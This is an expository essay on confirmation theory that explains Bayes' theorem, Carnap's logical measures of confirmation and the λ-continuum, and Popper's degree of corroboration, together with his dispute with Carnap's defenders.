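# Confirmation theory and the measurement of evidential support: Carnap, Popper, Good and Milne

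## What is being measured when evidence supports a hypothesis?

Confirmation theory is the branch of the philosophy of science that studies when evidence supports a hypothesis, and by how much. Philosophers use "confirm" in a weaker sense than the everyday one, so evidence can confirm a hypothesis while leaving it unproved and even improbable. In the 1950s, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper and the statistician I. J. Good did much to set the terms of the modern debate, and each tried to express support as a number. In 1996 the philosopher Peter Milne argued that only one of the many candidate measures was correct.

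Evidence rarely proves a hypothesis, so we need a theory of how it can support one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) traces this limit to David Hume's point that, in most cases of interest, many rival hypotheses are logically compatible with all the available information. People still judge some evidence to be better than other evidence, and they often agree. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, observed that scientists make such judgements readily but without an explicit theory. Formal logic had supplied criteria for valid deduction, but nothing comparable existed for confirmation.

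Hempel started from a rule that the French philosopher Jean Nicod had proposed in the 1920s. For a law of the form "all F are G", an F that is G is favourable and an F that is not G is unfavourable. Nicod presented this as an account of how facts affect a law's probability, but the rule only classifies facts and does not measure the size of their effect. Hempel separated the question of whether evidence confirms a hypothesis from the question of how far it does, and treated the first as more basic. He reasoned that nobody can count confirming instances before settling what a confirming instance is. He also worked on the second question, and the philosopher Jan Sprenger notes that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published a probabilistic measure of confirmation in the same year.

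Even deciding whether evidence supports a hypothesis is difficult. "All ravens are black" has the same content as "whatever is not black is not a raven". A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's rule it supports the second sentence. If logically equivalent sentences must receive the same support, the leaf also confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel accepted this result. He thought it looks absurd only because people bring in what they already know, in particular that non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. He wanted a definition of confirmation that assumed no such knowledge.

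### Bayes' theorem

Probability can take that knowledge into account and measure how much the evidence supports the hypothesis. Here h stands for the hypothesis, e for the evidence and b for the background knowledge, though the formulas omit b where it makes no difference. The conditional probability P(h|e) is the probability of h supposing e is true. By definition, it equals P(h and e) divided by P(e), provided P(e) is above zero.

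Suppose that 1% of the women in some region have a certain disease, and that a test for it is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who do not. (*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer 2011) uses these figures for breast cancer screening.) One woman tests positive. Let h be the hypothesis that she has the disease and e the positive result. The prior probability, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before we take the result into account, here 0.01. The posterior probability, P(h|e), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(e|h), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 0.9. The term can mislead, because in ordinary English "the likelihood of h" would mean the probability of h, and the two can differ greatly.

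Bayes' theorem links them. Both P(e) × P(h|e) and P(h) × P(e|h) equal the probability that h and e are true together. Setting the products equal and dividing by P(e) gives

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e).

The missing quantity is P(e), the overall chance of a positive result. Sick women contribute 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and healthy women 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891, for a total of 0.0981. The posterior is therefore 0.009/0.0981, or about 0.092. Counting women gives the same answer with less algebra. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 9 of these test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. So of the roughly 98 women who test positive, 9 have the disease.

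When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists this question, 60% said the woman's chance of having the disease was between 80% and 90%. Another 19% said 1%, which is the prior, as if the test result made no difference.

A second form of the theorem is handier for thinking about support. The odds on h are P(h)/P(not-h), so a probability of 0.01 makes odds of 1 to 99. Write out Bayes' theorem once for h and once for not-h, divide one by the other, and P(e) cancels:

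P(h|e)/P(not-h|e) = P(h)/P(not-h) × P(e|h)/P(e|not-h).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. For a medical test it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9/0.09 = 10. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which gives a probability of 10/109, again 0.092. The odds form separates what was believed beforehand (the prior odds) from what the test contributes (the Bayes factor), so two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is can still agree about the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) similarly notes that scientists often design experiments so that the likelihoods are not in dispute.

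The Bayes factor also shows why Nicod's rule fails. In 1967 Good described a situation in which a black raven is evidence against the law that all ravens are black. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, give a version with 1,000 birds. Someone knows that either 950 of the birds are ravens and 949 of those are black, or only 10 are ravens and all 10 are black. The law is true only in the second case. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. The chance of that was 0.01 if the law holds and 0.949 if it fails, so the observation divides the odds on the law by about 95. The case is contrived, but it shows that no rule can determine support from the form of h and e while ignoring b.

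### Firmness and increase in firmness

Whether the positive test supports the hypothesis that the woman is ill depends on what "support" means. She is probably healthy, since the posterior probability of illness is only 0.092, but the result has made her illness about nine times as probable as it was before the test.

Carnap called the probability of a hypothesis on the evidence, P(h|e), its firmness. On this reading, e confirms h when P(h|e) is high, which usually means above one half. The other reading is increase in firmness, also called incremental or relevance confirmation. On this reading, e confirms h when P(h|e) is greater than P(h), disconfirms it when P(h|e) is smaller, and is irrelevant when the two are equal. The two readings differ on both hypotheses in the disease test. The probability of "she is ill" rises from 0.01 to 0.092, so that hypothesis gains support but is still improbable.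 The probability of "she is healthy" falls from 0.99 to 0.908, which is a loss of support even though the hypothesis remains firm.

Firmness is also a poor guide to what a piece of evidence contributes. If the test had been negative, the probability that the woman is healthy would have been 0.999. "She is healthy" is therefore firm whichever way the test goes, so on the firmness reading both results confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a parent's guilt, and would have taken the absence of a report as confirming it too. Defining confirmation as an increase in firmness rules this out, because the prior P(h) is an average of P(h|e) and P(h|not-e), weighted by P(e) and P(not-e). If one of them is above P(h), the other must be below it.

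Hempel himself seems to have shifted between the two ideas, a charge that Carnap made in his own terms. Patrick Maher's *Confirmation Theory* (2005) traces the shift to two of Hempel's claims. The first is that a black raven confirms that all ravens are black. This is plausible if confirming a law means raising its probability, but not if it means making the law probable, since one bird cannot do that. The second is that a single piece of evidence never confirms two incompatible hypotheses. This is true of firmness, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more probable than not, but it is false of increase in firmness. For example, when a fair coin is tossed twice, "heads then tails" and "heads both times" are incompatible and each starts with a probability of 1/4, yet both rise to 1/2 if the first toss lands heads.

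The same confusion may explain the gynaecologists' answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* describes the base-rate fallacy, neglecting how rare a condition is, as mistaking incremental evidence for total evidence. People see that a result is strong evidence for a hypothesis and conclude that the hypothesis is now well supported overall. An answer of 80–90% fits this mistake, but it also fits the simpler one of reading the 90% likelihood as the posterior, and Gigerenzer's figures do not show which the gynaecologists made.

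Neither sense matches everyday usage. As Maher points out, a first toss of heads raises the probability that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times running, but nobody would ordinarily call that hypothesis confirmed. Both senses are still useful, because someone deciding whether to operate needs to know how firm the diagnosis is, and someone judging the test needs to know how much its result increases that firmness. Most of the dispute over measures concerns the increase.

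### Putting a number on it

A measure of support is a function that takes P(h), P(e) and P(h and e), all relative to b, and returns one number. In the example, these probabilities are 0.01, 0.0981 and 0.009, and together they determine the probability of every combination of sick or healthy with positive or negative. Firmness is one such function. There are many for increase in firmness, because there are many reasonable ways to measure how much higher the posterior is than the prior. One can subtract the prior from the posterior, divide the posterior by the prior, or do either with odds in place of probabilities.

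Some of these choices are harmless. For example, replacing probabilities with the corresponding odds changes the numbers but not their order. Two measures are ordinally equivalent when they always rank cases of support in the same order, and choosing between such measures is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Measures that are not ordinally equivalent can disagree about which of two hypotheses is better supported, or which of two experiments provides stronger support.

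Repeating the disease test shows the difference. Suppose the woman tests positive three times and the test's errors are independent. (Real repeat tests often share a source of error, which makes the later results weaker evidence.) Each positive result then multiplies the odds that she has the disease by 10.

| Positive results so far | Odds on h | Probability of h | Logarithm of the odds (base 10) |
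|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.010 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 0.092 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 0.503 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 0.910 | 1.00 |

The first result raised the probability by 8 percentage points and the second by 41, so measuring support by subtraction ranks the second far ahead. The Bayes factor is exactly the same for both. No rescaling can reconcile the two measures, because they rank the results differently. Subtraction makes the support from a test depend on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, while the Bayes factor does not.

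The last column shows why so many writers on the subject use logarithms. A Bayes factor of 1 means that e is irrelevant, so on the raw scale all evidence against a hypothesis falls between 0 and 1, while evidence in favour can take any value above 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, taking logarithms puts irrelevance at zero, support above it and counter-support below. A positive result scores 1, and a negative one, which multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.91, scores about −0.96. This makes it easy to see that a negative result is nearly as informative as a positive one. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so three positive results raise the log odds in three equal steps. Firmness is the hypothesis's position on this scale, and increase in firmness is how far the evidence has moved it. Taking logarithms does not change any ranking, since a quantity and its logarithm rise together.

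### What the probabilities are probabilities of

The arithmetic above holds whatever "probability" means, but the people in this debate disagreed about where the numbers come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts, which correspond to the logical, personal and statistical readings. On the logical reading, P(h|e) is the degree to which e supports h, an objective relation between the two statements that is the same for everyone. A personal probability is a particular individual's confidence in h. A statistical probability is a physical fact, such as how often a kind of event happens in the long run or how strongly a set-up tends to produce it.

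In the disease test, every probability, including the prior, can be read statistically, because someone can count how many women in the region are ill. Maher observes that a scientific theory is either true or false and has no long-run frequency of being true, so its prior has to be logical or personal. He favours the logical reading, because a scientist challenged for calling a theory probable in view of the evidence has to point to the evidence, not prove how firmly he believes the theory. Subjectivists hold that only personal probabilities are available here, and they accept that on their view "e supports h" is always short for a claim about e, h and somebody's prior degrees of belief.

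## How did Carnap derive degrees of confirmation from logic?

If P(h|e) is to be the same for everyone, something other than personal opinion must determine it. Carnap proposed that the meanings of h and e do. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he outlined a system for calculating P(h|e) from the two sentences alone, and he developed it at length in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

Carnap modelled degrees of confirmation on entailment. "Ann is a tall doctor" entails "Ann is a doctor", and we can know this without knowing anything about Ann. Carnap wanted c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h, to be a partial version of the same relation. It equals 1 when e entails h and 0 when e rules h out, and values in between express how close e comes to entailing h. The truth of a statement such as "c(h, e) = 3/4" would then not depend on facts about the world or on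 anyone's beliefs. Carnap also accepted statistical probability. He thought the long quarrel between the logical and frequency schools was futile, because they were describing two different concepts that science needs equally.

The economist John Maynard Keynes had described such a logical relation in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, if knowledge of e justifies a rational degree of belief x in h, then a probability relation of degree x holds between e and h, and this is not a matter of opinion. The encyclopedia article *Inductive Logic* raises the difficulty that the degree of belief e justifies seems to depend on what else a person knows. Carnap amended the definition to consider someone who knows only e. Keynes also thought some of these relations have no numerical value and allow only comparisons, whereas Carnap set out to calculate the values.

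### State descriptions and structure descriptions

A very small language might have three names, a, b and c, and one predicate, F. The names could stand for three marbles and F for "is red". A state description specifies, for every individual, whether it is F. With three marbles there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, and each describes one way the whole miniature world could be.

Carnap called the set of state descriptions in which a sentence is true its range. The range of "Fa and Fb" has two members, one in which c is red as well and one in which it is not. Entailment is then a matter of inclusion: e entails h when the whole range of e lies inside the range of h. If only part of it does, we need a way to say how large that part is. Carnap used a measure m, which gives each state description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The measure of a sentence is the total weight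 of its range, and

c(h, e) = m(h and e)/m(e).

This is the ordinary definition of conditional probability, with m as the prior. Bayes' theorem and the other standard theorems hold for any choice of weights. But as Carnap stressed, they only let us calculate new values of c from old ones, except in special cases where c is 0 or 1. The old values therefore depend on the choice of weights.

Weighting all state descriptions equally is the obvious choice, but it prevents observed individuals from affecting predictions about new ones. The 1950 book calls this measure m† (m-dagger), and here it gives each description 1/8. "Fa and Fb" then has measure 2/8 and "Fa and Fb and Fc" has 1/8, so the probability that the third marble is red, given that the first two are, is 1/2. It was also 1/2 before anyone looked at a marble, since Fc is true in four of the eight descriptions. In Carnap's own example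 of 101 individuals, m† gives the last one a probability of 1/2 of being F whether all, half or none of the first 100 are F. Equal weights treat the individuals like separate tosses of a coin already known to be fair. Carnap concluded that adopting m† would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

Carnap's alternative first groups state descriptions by structure. Two state descriptions have the same structure if swapping names turns one into the other, as with "a and b are red but c is not" and "a and c are red but b is not". A structure description specifies how many individuals are of each kind, but not which ones. Our language has four structure descriptions, one for each possible number of red marbles from zero to three. The measure m* gives each structure description the same weight, 1/4, and divides that weight equally among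 its state descriptions.

| Number of red marbles | State descriptions | Weight of each under m† | Weight of each under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Carnap wrote c* for the degree of confirmation based on m*. "Fa and Fb" now has measure 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and "Fa and Fb and Fc" has measure 1/4. So c*(Fc, Fa and Fb) = (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. The probability of Fc was 1/2 before any observation and 2/3 after one red marble, so each red marble makes the next one more probable.

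This works because m* gives more weight to uniform worlds. The description in which all three marbles are red has three times the weight of any mixed description. Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus explain in *Inductive Logic* (2020), a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, that he meant this feature of the definition of confirmation to replace the older metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

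Carnap's method of calculation is logical, but the step that makes learning from experience possible is a choice. He had a strong argument for symmetry, the requirement that state descriptions with the same structure get equal weight. Suppose there is a fourth marble, d. The evidence that a and b are red mentions neither c nor d, so it bears the same logical relation to Fc as to Fd and gives no reason to expect one more than the other. (The British philosopher W. E. Johnson had published the same requirement in 1924. According to Leitgeb and Carus, Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, then forgotten it.) But m† is symmetrical too, so symmetry alone does not allow learning from experience. c* allows it because it also gives equal weight to structure descriptions, and Carnap had no comparable argument for doing that. He admitted that only the consequences of c* could justify choosing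 it.

### The continuum of inductive methods

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap treated c* as one member of an infinite family. Suppose someone has observed n individuals, of which n_F were F, and the language sorts individuals into k kinds, of which F is one. The probability that the next individual is F is

(n_F + λ/k)/(n + λ).

The number λ (lambda) determines how slowly observations change expectations. It acts like λ imaginary earlier observations spread evenly over the k kinds. Our example has two kinds, red and not red, so k = 2. If λ is also 2, two red marbles out of two give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, as before. In general, c* is the case in which λ equals k.

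| λ | Next marble red, after 2 red out of 2 | Next marble red, after 20 red out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At one extreme, when λ = 0, the probability equals the observed frequency, so after a single red marble the next would be certain to be red. Carnap had already rejected this rule as implausible in 1945. At the other extreme, an infinite λ gives m†, and no amount of evidence changes the probability.

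### Two meanings of "confirmation"

The number 3/4 is a firmness, and it would be the same whether the evidence had raised or lowered the probability of Fc. Carnap's book did not keep to this meaning of confirmation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* points out that Carnap measures how far e confirms h by c(h, e), but judges whether e confirms h at all by whether e raises the probability of h. Carnap had accused Hempel of much the same confusion. Popper criticized the double meaning in his attack on the book.

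Carnap separated them in the preface to the second edition, in 1962, where he named them firmness and increase in firmness. The philosopher Branden Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, quotes the passage, in which Carnap assumed for simplicity that no other evidence had come in before. The natural way to calculate the increase is to subtract, which gives the difference measure that later writers credit to Carnap:

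D = P(h|e) − P(h).

For the two red marbles, D is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The first marble contributes 1/6 by raising the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and the second contributes the remaining 1/12. With m†, the firmness of Fc is 1/2 and D is zero, so Carnap's complaint that m† prevents learning was about the increase in firmness. Fitelson finds it strange that Carnap held this against a measure of firmness. It is less strange given that Carnap also intended the number to guide expectations, because expectations that ignore evidence are unreliable. Despite the preface, almost all of the book is still about firmness rather than D.

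### Dependence on the language

Suppose we add a second predicate, "is large", to the language, although nobody has checked the marbles' sizes. There are now four kinds of marble: large red, small red, large non-red and small non-red. Being red covers two of them. For a property that covers w of the k kinds, Carnap's formula for c* is (n_F + w)/(n + k). After two red marbles, the probability that the third is red is therefore (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3, down from 3/4, and D drops from 1/4 to 1/6. Adding a word for size to the language lowers both values, although the evidence and the hypothesis are the same as before.

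Carnap accepted this, writing in the 1950 book that degree of confirmation, like all semantic concepts, is relative to a language system. Counting kinds also let him avoid a contradiction in the older theory of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who gave every property a probability of 1/2 before any evidence. If each of the four kinds of marble had a probability of 1/2, the total would be 2, so Carnap gives each 1/4. This removes the inconsistency, but two people with different vocabularies can still calculate different degrees of support from the same marbles, and the formula does not show that either has made a mistake.

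The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1946 that the choice of predicates can even reverse a prediction. In his example, someone has drawn one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE Day, and every marble was red. A marble has the predicate S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are therefore both red and S. In a language whose only predicate is "red", c* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble is red. In a language whose only predicate is S, the same formula gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble is S, and therefore almost certainly not red, since it is drawn after VE Day.

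Carnap replied that the basic predicates of a language for induction should be purely qualitative, and S is not, because its definition mentions a date. This is hard to turn into a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives the example of water, which is solid below 0°C and liquid above it. If a concept can involve a change at a certain temperature, it is unclear why a change at a certain time should disqualify one. Goodman preferred predicates like "red" that are entrenched in our language, which makes support depend partly on how people have used words. Leitgeb and Carus defend Carnap by noting that every theory of induction has to choose its concepts. That is fair, but logical form cannot settle the choice, because "red" and S have the same form in their respective languages, so Carnap's rule would have to rely on what the predicates mean.

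Critics also doubted that such languages could ever be rich enough for science. Putnam (1956) reported the frequent criticism that Carnap had defined degree of confirmation only for extremely simple languages. Most of Carnap's results for c* covered properties such as "is red" but not relations such as "is heavier than", and in an infinite universe c* gave universal laws a probability of zero. The mathematician Jeff Paris and his collaborators later extended many of the results to relations, but applying the method to real theories remains a problem even in a richer language. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), finds it extremely dubious that scientists should formalise rival theories of gravitation and set their priors from the structure of the sentences. He reports that most now think logical structure alone cannot determine how far evidence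 supports a hypothesis.

### The choice of lambda

Even within one language, someone has to choose λ. Two red marbles give D = 1/4 if λ is 2 but only 1/12 if λ is 10. The choice matters less as evidence accumulates. After 1,000 draws, all red, the probability that the next marble is red is 0.999 if λ is 2 and 0.995 if λ is 10. But a theory of support should also apply when evidence is scarce, and then the degree of support depends heavily on λ. Fitelson concludes that c was never really a relation between just two sentences. Until someone sets λ, "c(h, e) = 3/4" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be true by logic.

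In 1952 Carnap replied that an inductive method is a tool. People replace a saw or a car when they find one that suits them better, and they can change λ for similar reasons, including how well their predictions have turned out. But this last reason is circular, because expecting a method to keep working because it has worked so far is itself an induction, and λ is supposed to determine how much weight to give past results. Carnap also knew that no method is best in every possible world. Low values of λ do well where the world is uniform, and high values do better where the individuals are evenly mixed. By 1963 he preferred to choose a method on principle rather than by its track record. He held that the reasons for the axioms of inductive logic are a priori and rest on intuitive judgements about which inductions are valid. This avoids the circularity, but people's intuitions may differ,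 and they do not single out one value of λ.

In 1963 Putnam published a proof that raises a related problem. He showed that for any computable confirmation function that meets certain conditions, as c* does, there is some computable pattern in an endless series of individuals whose probability never approaches 1, even if every observation fits it. Carnap was willing to consider Putnam's proposed solution, which was to have the method take account of the hypotheses that scientists have actually proposed. Support would then depend on the history of science as well as on h and e. Leitgeb and Carus conclude more broadly that every reasonable inductive method makes assumptions and fails where they are false. On their view, Carnap's systems are valuable because they make some of these assumptions explicit.

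Fitelson suggests making the dependence explicit in another way, by treating support as a relation between h, e and a probability model. In the standard model of drawing from a pack of cards, for example, the probability of a face card is 12/52, and learning that the card is a ten or a jack raises it to 1/2. Given the model, this follows mathematically, without a logical prior. Whether the evidence supports the hypothesis depends on whether the model fits the actual draw, which is a factual question. The calculation remains certain, but Fitelson gives up Carnap's hope that logic would also supply the probabilities.

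### From logic to rational belief

In his later work, Carnap moved some way towards those who treat probability as degree of belief. He distinguished a person's credence, their degree of belief at a particular time, from credibility, the starting point from which a rational person's credences would develop as evidence came in. He required symmetry only of credibility. He agreed that someone who knows that marble c came from a different bag may rationally have different expectations about c and d.

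He also kept widening the class of starting functions he would accept. His student Richard Jeffrey went further and accepted any function that obeys the laws of probability, but Carnap continued to require symmetry. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the same mathematical condition under the name "exchangeability", but subjectivists like him treat it as an assumption that a person may or may not make about particular data.

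Measuring support with a starting function that contains no evidence helps avoid the problem of old evidence. If a scientist already knows e, the scientist's own P(e) is 1, so P(h|e) equals P(h) and D is zero. It then appears that e gives h no support, even if e is the main reason for believing h. In Carnap's starting function, P(e) is normally well below 1, so e can still raise the probability of h. Leitgeb and Carus credit this defence to the philosopher Peter Brössel.

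Carnap's project still has supporters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, revised in 2025, lists Maher, Paris, James Franklin and Roberto Festa among those who have continued to work in its spirit, but says that many philosophers consider its difficulties insurmountable. In 2010 Maher argued that Carnap's probabilities are logical because they can be defined by purely mathematical means. Leitgeb and Carus object that this test is too weak, since mathematics can also define measures that violate symmetry. Jon Williamson defends an objective form of Bayesianism that, like Carnap's, puts constraints on priors beyond the laws of probability.

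Timothy Williamson, in work from 1998, also starts from an initial probability, which measures something like how plausible a hypothesis is before any investigation. Unlike Carnap, he does not assume that the syntax of a language can define it. This avoids the objections about vocabulary and λ, but Williamson provides no way to calculate the values, whereas Carnap built his system to calculate them.

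## Why did Popper deny that degree of confirmation is a probability?

Carnap assumed that a probability can express how well evidence confirms a hypothesis. Karl Popper thought this was a mistake, wherever the probabilities came from. He held that no amount of evidence can establish a universal theory, but one accepted counter-instance refutes it, so scientists learn by trying to refute their theories. He wanted to measure how severely a theory had been tested and how well it had performed.

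In 1934 Popper named this *Grad der Bewährung*. Carnap translated it as "degree of confirmation" in 1936 and later used the English term for P(h|e). Popper protested in a short note in 1954 and eventually switched to "degree of corroboration" to avoid confusion. In the note he also used an example with coloured counters to argue that degree of confirmation, in his sense, cannot be a probability.

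### Support without high probability

A counter is blue, green, red or yellow, with each colour equally likely. (Popper forgot to add that there are no other colours, as Vincent pointed out in *Corroboration and Probability* (1963).) Let h₁ be "the counter is blue", h₂ "the counter is not red" and e "the counter is not yellow". Learning e leaves three equally likely colours.

| Hypothesis | Probability before e | Probability after e |
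|---|---|---|
| h₁: blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| h₂: not red | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The evidence supports h₁ and counts against h₂, yet h₂ is still twice as probable. If P(h|e) were the degree to which e confirms h, e would confirm the hypothesis it undermines twice as strongly as the one it supports. The hypothesis "she is healthy" showed the same pattern in the disease test. Popper explained that P(h|e) depends heavily on P(h), which has nothing to do with the evidence. He suspected that the phrase "degree of confirmation of h by e" hid this, and that nobody would make the mistake if they spoke of e's power to support h.

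Another example from the note shows that degree of confirmation cannot be any other probability either. The hypotheses are "blue or green" and "blue or red", and the evidence is "blue or yellow". Each hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 with or without the evidence, so the evidence is irrelevant to each. But their conjunction is that the counter is blue, and the evidence raises the probability of this from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence therefore supports the conjunction more than it supports either hypothesis. A conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts, so degrees of support do not obey the laws of probability.

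### Content and severity

Popper's other argument concerned what scientists want from a theory. "Science does not aim, primarily, at high probabilities", he wrote. It aims at informative theories that experience supports. The more a statement rules out, the more informative it is, but the less probable. A tautology such as "it will rain or it will not" has a probability of 1 because it rules out nothing. Popper measured the content of h by 1 − P(h), and he used the same number for testability because a theory that rules out more can be wrong in more ways. If scientists wanted high probabilities, they would prefer theories that go as little as possible beyond the known facts, but they try to avoid such theories as ad hoc.

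Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, illustrates the point with two theories of light. Fresnel's theory treats light as a wave. Maxwell's theory entails Fresnel's and adds an account of electromagnetism, so no evidence can make it more probable than Fresnel's. Yet Popper says that most physicists would call Maxwell's theory better supported, because it has also passed tests in areas where Fresnel's predicts nothing.

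On this account, a test is severe when a successful result would be improbable without the theory. Adams and Leverrier used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet. The discovery of Neptune there supported the theory strongly, because a new planet was very unlikely to turn up by chance in such a small patch of sky. The astronomer James Challis had seen Neptune earlier but had not noticed it move. An unfamiliar star near that spot was not unusual, so he thought little of it.

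In 1958 Popper added an argument about a penny. Before anyone has tossed it, the probability that a given toss will land heads is 1/2. After a million tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, the probability for the next toss is still 1/2. Judged by this probability, the million tosses are irrelevant, although we learn a great deal about the penny from them. Popper's solution was to treat the tosses as evidence for a different hypothesis, that the penny's chance of heads is 1/2, which they strongly corroborate.

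The example shows that a single probability may not reflect how much evidence it is based on, but other probabilities in the same system do reflect this. Under Carnap's rule with λ = 2, if the first toss of a penny lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the penny has already been tossed a million times, with equal numbers of heads and tails, one more head raises that probability by about half a millionth.

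### Popper's measure of corroboration

Popper began with a measure of explanatory power, which compares the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with its probability overall:

E(h, e) = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) + P(e)].

The numerator, P(e|h) − P(e), is positive when e supports h and negative when e counts against it. Used alone, this difference would make some refutations seem trivial. When a very precise measurement refutes h, P(e|h) is zero and P(e) is tiny, so the difference is close to zero. Dividing by the sum, P(e|h) + P(e), gives −1 for every refutation. E is also higher when h passes a more severe test. If h entails e, E is 0.33 when P(e) is 0.5 and 0.98 when P(e) is 0.01.

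He then defined the degree of corroboration as

C(h, e) = E(h, e) × [1 + P(h) × P(h|e)].

In the first example with counters, P(e) is 3/4. Since a blue counter cannot be yellow, P(e|h₁) is 1 and E is (1/4)/(7/4) = 1/7. The factor in brackets is 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 13/12, so C is about 0.155. For h₂, P(e|h₂) is 2/3, E is −1/17 and the factor is 3/2, so C is about −0.088. h₁, the hypothesis that the evidence supports, now scores higher.

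Popper listed nine conditions, or desiderata, that a measure of corroboration should satisfy, and later added a tenth. The main ones are:

- C is positive if e supports h, zero if e is irrelevant and negative if e counts against h.
- C is −1 if e refutes h.
- C is never higher than the content of h, 1 − P(h), and equals it if e entails h. A tautology therefore always scores zero.
- If two hypotheses have the same prior, the one with the higher posterior has the higher C.
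- If h entails e, C is higher the less probable e is.
- If h entails e, then for any given e, C is higher the more probable h is.

Popper wanted the last condition because anyone can add an untested claim to a theory, and the enlarged theory should not be as well corroborated as the original. E fails this condition because it gives both theories the same score when both entail the evidence. The bracketed factor in C gives the original a higher score.

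Popper called the exact formula unimportant. He wanted to show that his conditions were consistent with one another, and a single function that meets them all is enough to prove it. Because that function is not a probability, it also shows that there is a coherent alternative to P(h|e). He soon published a simpler formula that meets the same conditions:

C(h, e) = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) − P(h and e) + P(e)].

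For the counters this gives 0.167 and −0.091. Others proposed logarithmic measures, and Good claimed that a measure of his own met Popper's desiderata.

Popper's two formulas for degree of confirmation can rank the same two cases differently, although he believed that all satisfactory formulas would give the same ranking and so leave nothing of philosophical interest to choose between them. Suppose that one of 100 tickets will win, each with the same chance. In the first case, h is "ticket 1 wins" and e is "the winner is among the first 50". In the second, h is "the winner is among the first 25" and e is "the winner is among the first 55". The original formula gives 0.333 for the first case and 0.323 for the second, but the simpler one gives 0.336 and 0.346, which reverses the order. Popper's conditions are consistent, but they do not determine how to rank every pair of cases.

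Popper also insisted that C measures corroboration only if e reports sincere attempts to refute h by the severest tests available. Someone who wants to confirm that all swans are white can count every white swan and, by Hempel's reasoning, every black cormorant. For Popper, either bird supports the theory only in special circumstances, for example if there had been good reason to think it would turn out to be a black swan.

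Popper admitted that no formula can capture sincerity. He replied that probability theorists also rely on an informal condition, since P(h|e) is a guide to belief only if e includes all the evidence a person has. The comparison is fair, but a critic can find missing evidence more easily than a lack of sincerity. Part of Popper's requirement can be checked without knowing anyone's motives, because he also asked that e be improbable on the background knowledge b.

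Popper denied that any of this solved the problem of induction. C measures how reasonable it is to accept a guess for the time being, and a well-corroborated theory may still have a very low probability. In 1983 he and David Miller went further and argued that probabilistic support is never inductive.

### The exchange with Bar-Hillel and Kemeny

Popper's 1954 note criticized Carnap mainly in a footnote. Carnap had written that practically all modern theories accept that degree of confirmation follows the laws of probability, and Popper objected that he himself had introduced the concept precisely to deny this. The footnote drew more attention than the rest of the note. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked with Carnap, replied in 1955 that the criticism was purely verbal and that Carnap had anticipated Popper's points. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in a review that Popper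 did not seem to realize that others now used the term "degree of confirmation" in a different sense.

An explicandum, in Carnap's terminology, is the informal idea that a precise definition is meant to replace. Bar-Hillel and Kemeny thought that Carnap and Popper had different explicanda and had given them the same name. According to *Discussion* (Vincent, 1963), Bar-Hillel and Kemeny both thought Popper's idea was close to what Carnap called "relevance", and Kemeny suggested renaming Carnap's main concept "degree of credibility".

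Popper answered Bar-Hillel in *‘Content’ and ‘Degree of Confirmation’* (1955) and again in 1956. Michalos, in *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, quotes his remark that Bar-Hillel now forced him to criticize Carnap's theory further. Popper argued that Carnap himself had confused the two ideas by using "confirm" in two senses in his 1950 book. In the example of the counters, this means that e confirms h₁ and does not confirm h₂, yet confirms h₂ to a higher degree. Carnap wrote in the same book that it would be self-contradictory to call one thing warm and another not warm if the second is warmer. Popper concluded that Carnap's theory contradicted itself and that the fault lay in its foundations.

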